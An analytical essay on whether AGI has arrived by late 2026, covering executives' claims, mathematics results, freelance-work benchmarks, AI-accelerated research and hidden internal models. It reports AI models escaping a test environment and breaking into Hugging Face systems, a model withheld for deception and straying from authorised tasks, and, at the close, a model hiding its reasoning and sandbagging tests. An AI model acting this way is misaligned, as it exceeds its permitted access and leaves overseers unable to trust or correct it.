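A few days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also announced that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). He had said much the same in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, but pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. Kahn reports that in the same conversation Huang put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and profits when customers believe that more chips will bring more intelligence. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's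 selling GPUs* also connects his announcements to Nvidia's sales.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less clear. In July he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Gizmodo. He told customers at a preview of Astra that he expected it to invent things that mattered, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). But he has called AGI a poorly defined and irrelevant marketing term. His August forecast that OpenAI would have AGI internally by the end of the year suggests that he didn't think Astra was AGI.

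The best-known case from outside the industry came seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (2026) argued that machines with general intelligence already existed. They concluded that current systems qualify "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*) once people stop holding machines to tests that humans would fail. No person is an expert in everything, for example, so it would be unfair to demand that of a machine. They also thought that Alan Turing would have been satisfied. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

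*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". General intelligence can come in degrees, so a system may have some of it and still be worse than most adults at many things, whereas "AGI" usually refers to a milestone. Another objection is that the comment treats people and language models as black boxes to be compared by their outputs, although engineers designed the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. How the models work matters for whether they understand anything, but it matters less for dating the first AGI, because the usual definitions depend only on what a machine can do.

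Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, called Astra impressive within hours of its release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) labelled his verdict very tentative and said the important unknown was how robust Astra's abilities are. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Marcus has a reputation at stake too, because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He took Astra's note-taking in games as vindication.

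Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, offered to eat his hat if nobody could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't (Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026)). This is a good challenge to a claim that Astra matches people at everything, but most definitions of AGI require less.

### Very deep, but how broad?

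The mathematics that followed in the autumn is the best evidence of depth. Astra had already scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by a different, unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore got somewhere with

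372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9%

of them. No human mathematician could do that across so many problems. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in any dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI dates the proof to 18 October and a version in the proof-checking language Lean to the following day.

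In November the company released a proof about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. With two n-by-n grids, the method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. OpenAI had published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, and the November proof shows that no method can have a lower one, as Andreas Maier explained in an article on the result. For grids with 10,000 rows, the school method and OpenAI's need roughly

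10,000³ = 10¹² and 10,000^2.25 = 10⁹

operations, a thousandfold difference. The formula leaves out a constant factor, which could be so large that nobody uses the new method in practice.

On the scale in Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", this ranks at or near the top for depth in mathematics. But DeepMind's Go program was also far better than any person at Go, and "Competent AGI" has to cover most non-physical tasks. Mathematics is unusually well suited to machines because a proof checker can reliably mark millions of attempts. Marcus's prediction about checkable work has held up well.

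The results do weaken one of his other arguments. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would master most of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In September he knew of no system that had done any of them. One of the tasks is to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. After the local smoothing proof, that task looks close to done, if it isn't already.

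Breadth is harder to judge from published evidence. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues scored GPT-5 on ten kinds of mental ability and gave it 57%, where 100% matches a well-educated adult. Todd points out that it was near the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics and far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing. That result is now several model generations old. In early 2026 Todd also said that models still often got simple web navigation wrong, whereas Brockman called Astra's ability to use a computer particularly important. According to Axios, OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court, but a demonstration chosen by the seller doesn't show how often the model fails at such tasks.

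DeepMind's definition also requires a machine to know when to ask for help. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, without asking first, as a competent contractor would have. OpenAI says it took particular care to teach Astra to stay within the user's intentions, but one such lapse can do more harm than a large amount of correct routine work can make up for.

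Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have probably reached "Competent AGI" if "most tasks" means short jobs at a desk, but probably not if it includes projects that take a person a week. Independent laboratories are ahead either way, although Google is close behind.

### Paid work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced a more direct test of economic ability, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including animations, architectural drawings, games and data analyses. On average, a project had taken about 29 hours and cost about $630. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and produces its own version, which human judges compare with the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects where the judges think a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

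| Model or agent | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Best agent when the index opened | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | November 2026 | 41.3% |

*The November scores are from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, so the company was reporting on its own product and a competitor's.*

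If the set of projects is still the same size, the best score has gone from six projects to about 99 in 13 months. An agent exactly as good as the freelancers should score at least 50%, because ties count in its favour. Treating the 240 projects as a random sample of such work gives a 95% interval of

41.3 ± 1.96 × √(41.3 × 58.7 ÷ 240) ≈ 41.3 ± 6.2,

or 35% to 48%. Fable 5.2 is therefore still a little worse than the people it is competing with, but another improvement half as large as the one from Opus 5.5 would take it past them.

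The index could understate or overstate how much paid work language models can do. It contains a lot of video, design and 3D work, which is difficult for language models, so they may do better in law or accounting. But it excludes jobs that involve meeting a client, working in a team or doing anything physical, and much paid work involves at least one of these.

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at most valuable work. No published result comes close to showing that, and the model that Brockman associated with AGI succeeded at about a fifth of these freelance projects. OpenAI also uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans this meant and what the systems had to be smarter at.

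On this evidence, Anthropic, also an independent laboratory, is closest to the charter's threshold. Employers might replace many freelancers before anyone crosses it. A café owner, for example, may well prefer a $5 menu design to a slightly better one for $200.

### Is AI research going ten times faster?

OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. At the end of September, Altman announced that it had reached the first goal (Constantin 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). An AI intern can be very useful, but even thousands of copies are unlikely to make a laboratory ten times faster.

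In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Suppose that a project used to take 100 days and that Claude now does 26 days' worth of it instantly. The other 74 days remain, so the project goes only

100 ÷ 74 ≈ 1.35

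times as fast. The same calculation for larger shares shows how much has to change before the total speeds up tenfold.

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Overall speed-up |
|---:|---:|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Claude presumably also helps with the work that people lead. But for a tenfold speed-up, those 74 days would have to shrink to ten, so researchers would have to do everything they still led 7.4 times as fast. Some of that time can't shrink much. A cleverer assistant may make a week-long experiment on 10,000 chips unnecessary, but it won't make the chips run faster.

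Claude led about 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, a 35-fold increase in the odds that it led a given piece. If the odds rose that much again, it would lead about 92% by February 2027. Two data points are a very poor basis for a forecast, especially since companies tend to hand over the easiest work first. But a tenfold speed-up within a year or two would no longer require anything very unusual to happen.

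Todd suggests another test of whether AI has automated the research, which is to ask whether progress would slow more if a laboratory stopped using AI than if it dismissed all its human researchers. The answer at Anthropic is presumably no if people still lead 74% of the work.

OpenAI's prediction losses look more dramatic because, by Cotra and Denain's calculation, they are now falling about seven times as fast as they did before 2026. That is close to the factor of ten in AIR-10, but AIR-10 counts only the speed of research on algorithms. Losses also fall with more chips and more text, and Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest ever.

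The sevenfold figure could also understate what OpenAI's researchers achieved, since standard scaling laws predicted a slowdown, with each further reduction in loss normally taking more computing than the last. Something has clearly improved at OpenAI, and AI may have contributed. The company told reporters that Astra was the first model for which other models did a significant part of the supervision during training. But OpenAI wrote in its post on the losses that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which implies that it hadn't started.

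Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own AI progress. In October, according to Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of ability was rising at a steady rate. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more compute and investment in the organisation. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

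Both accounts could be true. Google released several models between the two accounts, and AI can contribute a lot to each model without speeding up progress if the problems are also getting harder. The October account deserves more weight because it included numbers and was less flattering for an AI company to give.

None of this shows a tenfold speed-up, and nobody has announced the randomised test that the AIR-10 workshop proposed. The published figures fit anything from almost no speed-up to research going a few times faster. Anthropic and OpenAI look closest, so the most likely setting is again an independent laboratory. That ranking is less certain than the one for paid work, because each company chooses what to measure about itself.

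### The models nobody outside can use

In the 1970s GCHQ could keep a discovery secret because hardly anyone knew it was working on the problem. AI companies advertise what they are working on but keep some results to themselves. In October, mathematicians could read hundreds of papers by OpenAI's model but could not ask it questions.

Altman told Axios in early September, before even Astra was available to the public, that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". He had an obvious reason to say so, but the mathematics in October made the claim more credible. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The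 *Journal* reported more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. Cancelling a release doesn't delete a model, so researchers inside the company could in principle go on using it.

The public learned of another unreleased OpenAI model because it was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Altman said afterwards that the company had slowed parts of its most advanced research and delayed a major round of reinforcement learning, according to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*.

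Safety is one reason to hold a model back. A company may also be short of chips to serve it, or worry that competitors will train their own models on its answers. The incentive would be much stronger for a machine that sped up AI research tenfold. If its owner sold access, every other laboratory could buy the same acceleration. If it kept the machine to itself for three months, it could do

3 × 10 = 30

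months' worth of research on algorithms before anyone else started. It would still have only three months' worth of new chips, and a company that depends on investors might not be able to afford to withhold its best product for long. It could get around that by selling a weaker model while using the stronger one internally.

### What could outsiders find out?

A company has a model before its customers can use it, so the first AGI will spend at least its first days in private, unless new software turns an already released model into AGI. Astra's largest customers saw it about a month before the public did, and OpenAI's staff must have had it for longer.

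Governments have limited powers to inspect companies' models during that period. Brockman said that American officials had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes, but Constantin points out that such reviews are voluntary and don't amount to permission to release a model. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, so its powers might never apply to a machine that a company kept in-house.

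California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes a little further. It requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Officials could learn from these summaries that a company was worried about a powerful internal model. But the law doesn't require a company to disclose that it has reached AGI, and a company that considered its model safe might have little to report.

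Investors may find out more, because Anthropic now has public shareholders. If it built a machine capable of most human work, its lawyers would have to consider whether those shareholders needed to know. OpenAI has fewer disclosure obligations, and as of late September Altman had no timetable for selling shares to the public, according to Constantin.

Leaks are probably the best source of evidence about whether a company has already built AGI. News that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra reached a newspaper before the planned release date. Thousands of people at the leading companies know something about unreleased models, and they change jobs often and talk to friends at other laboratories. It would be surprising if a company kept an AGI completely secret for a year. Keeping it secret for a few months is quite plausible, particularly if the employees didn't agree that it was AGI and so saw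 nothing special to reveal.

A satellite can show that a data centre is running but not whether the model inside is Astra or its successor. Outsiders would have a better clue if the company released an unexplained run of good products, needed far fewer new researchers, or used more of its chips for research while turning customers away. All of these signs have ordinary explanations, so they would justify suspicion more than belief.

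Even a company that announced its AGI would have trouble convincing people without letting them test it. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got to try Astra before its release and sceptics didn't. A machine kept private might have no independent testers, and outsiders might see only selected achievements, such as a proof or a drug design. Anyone with the right software can check a proof, but it would be little evidence that the machine that wrote it could run a school.

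The staff might not be sure either. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, although it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. If a later model could hide its reasoning and deliberately did badly on a test, its developers might underestimate it. They could then sincerely deny having built the first general machine intelligence, even if it had been running in their data centre for months.
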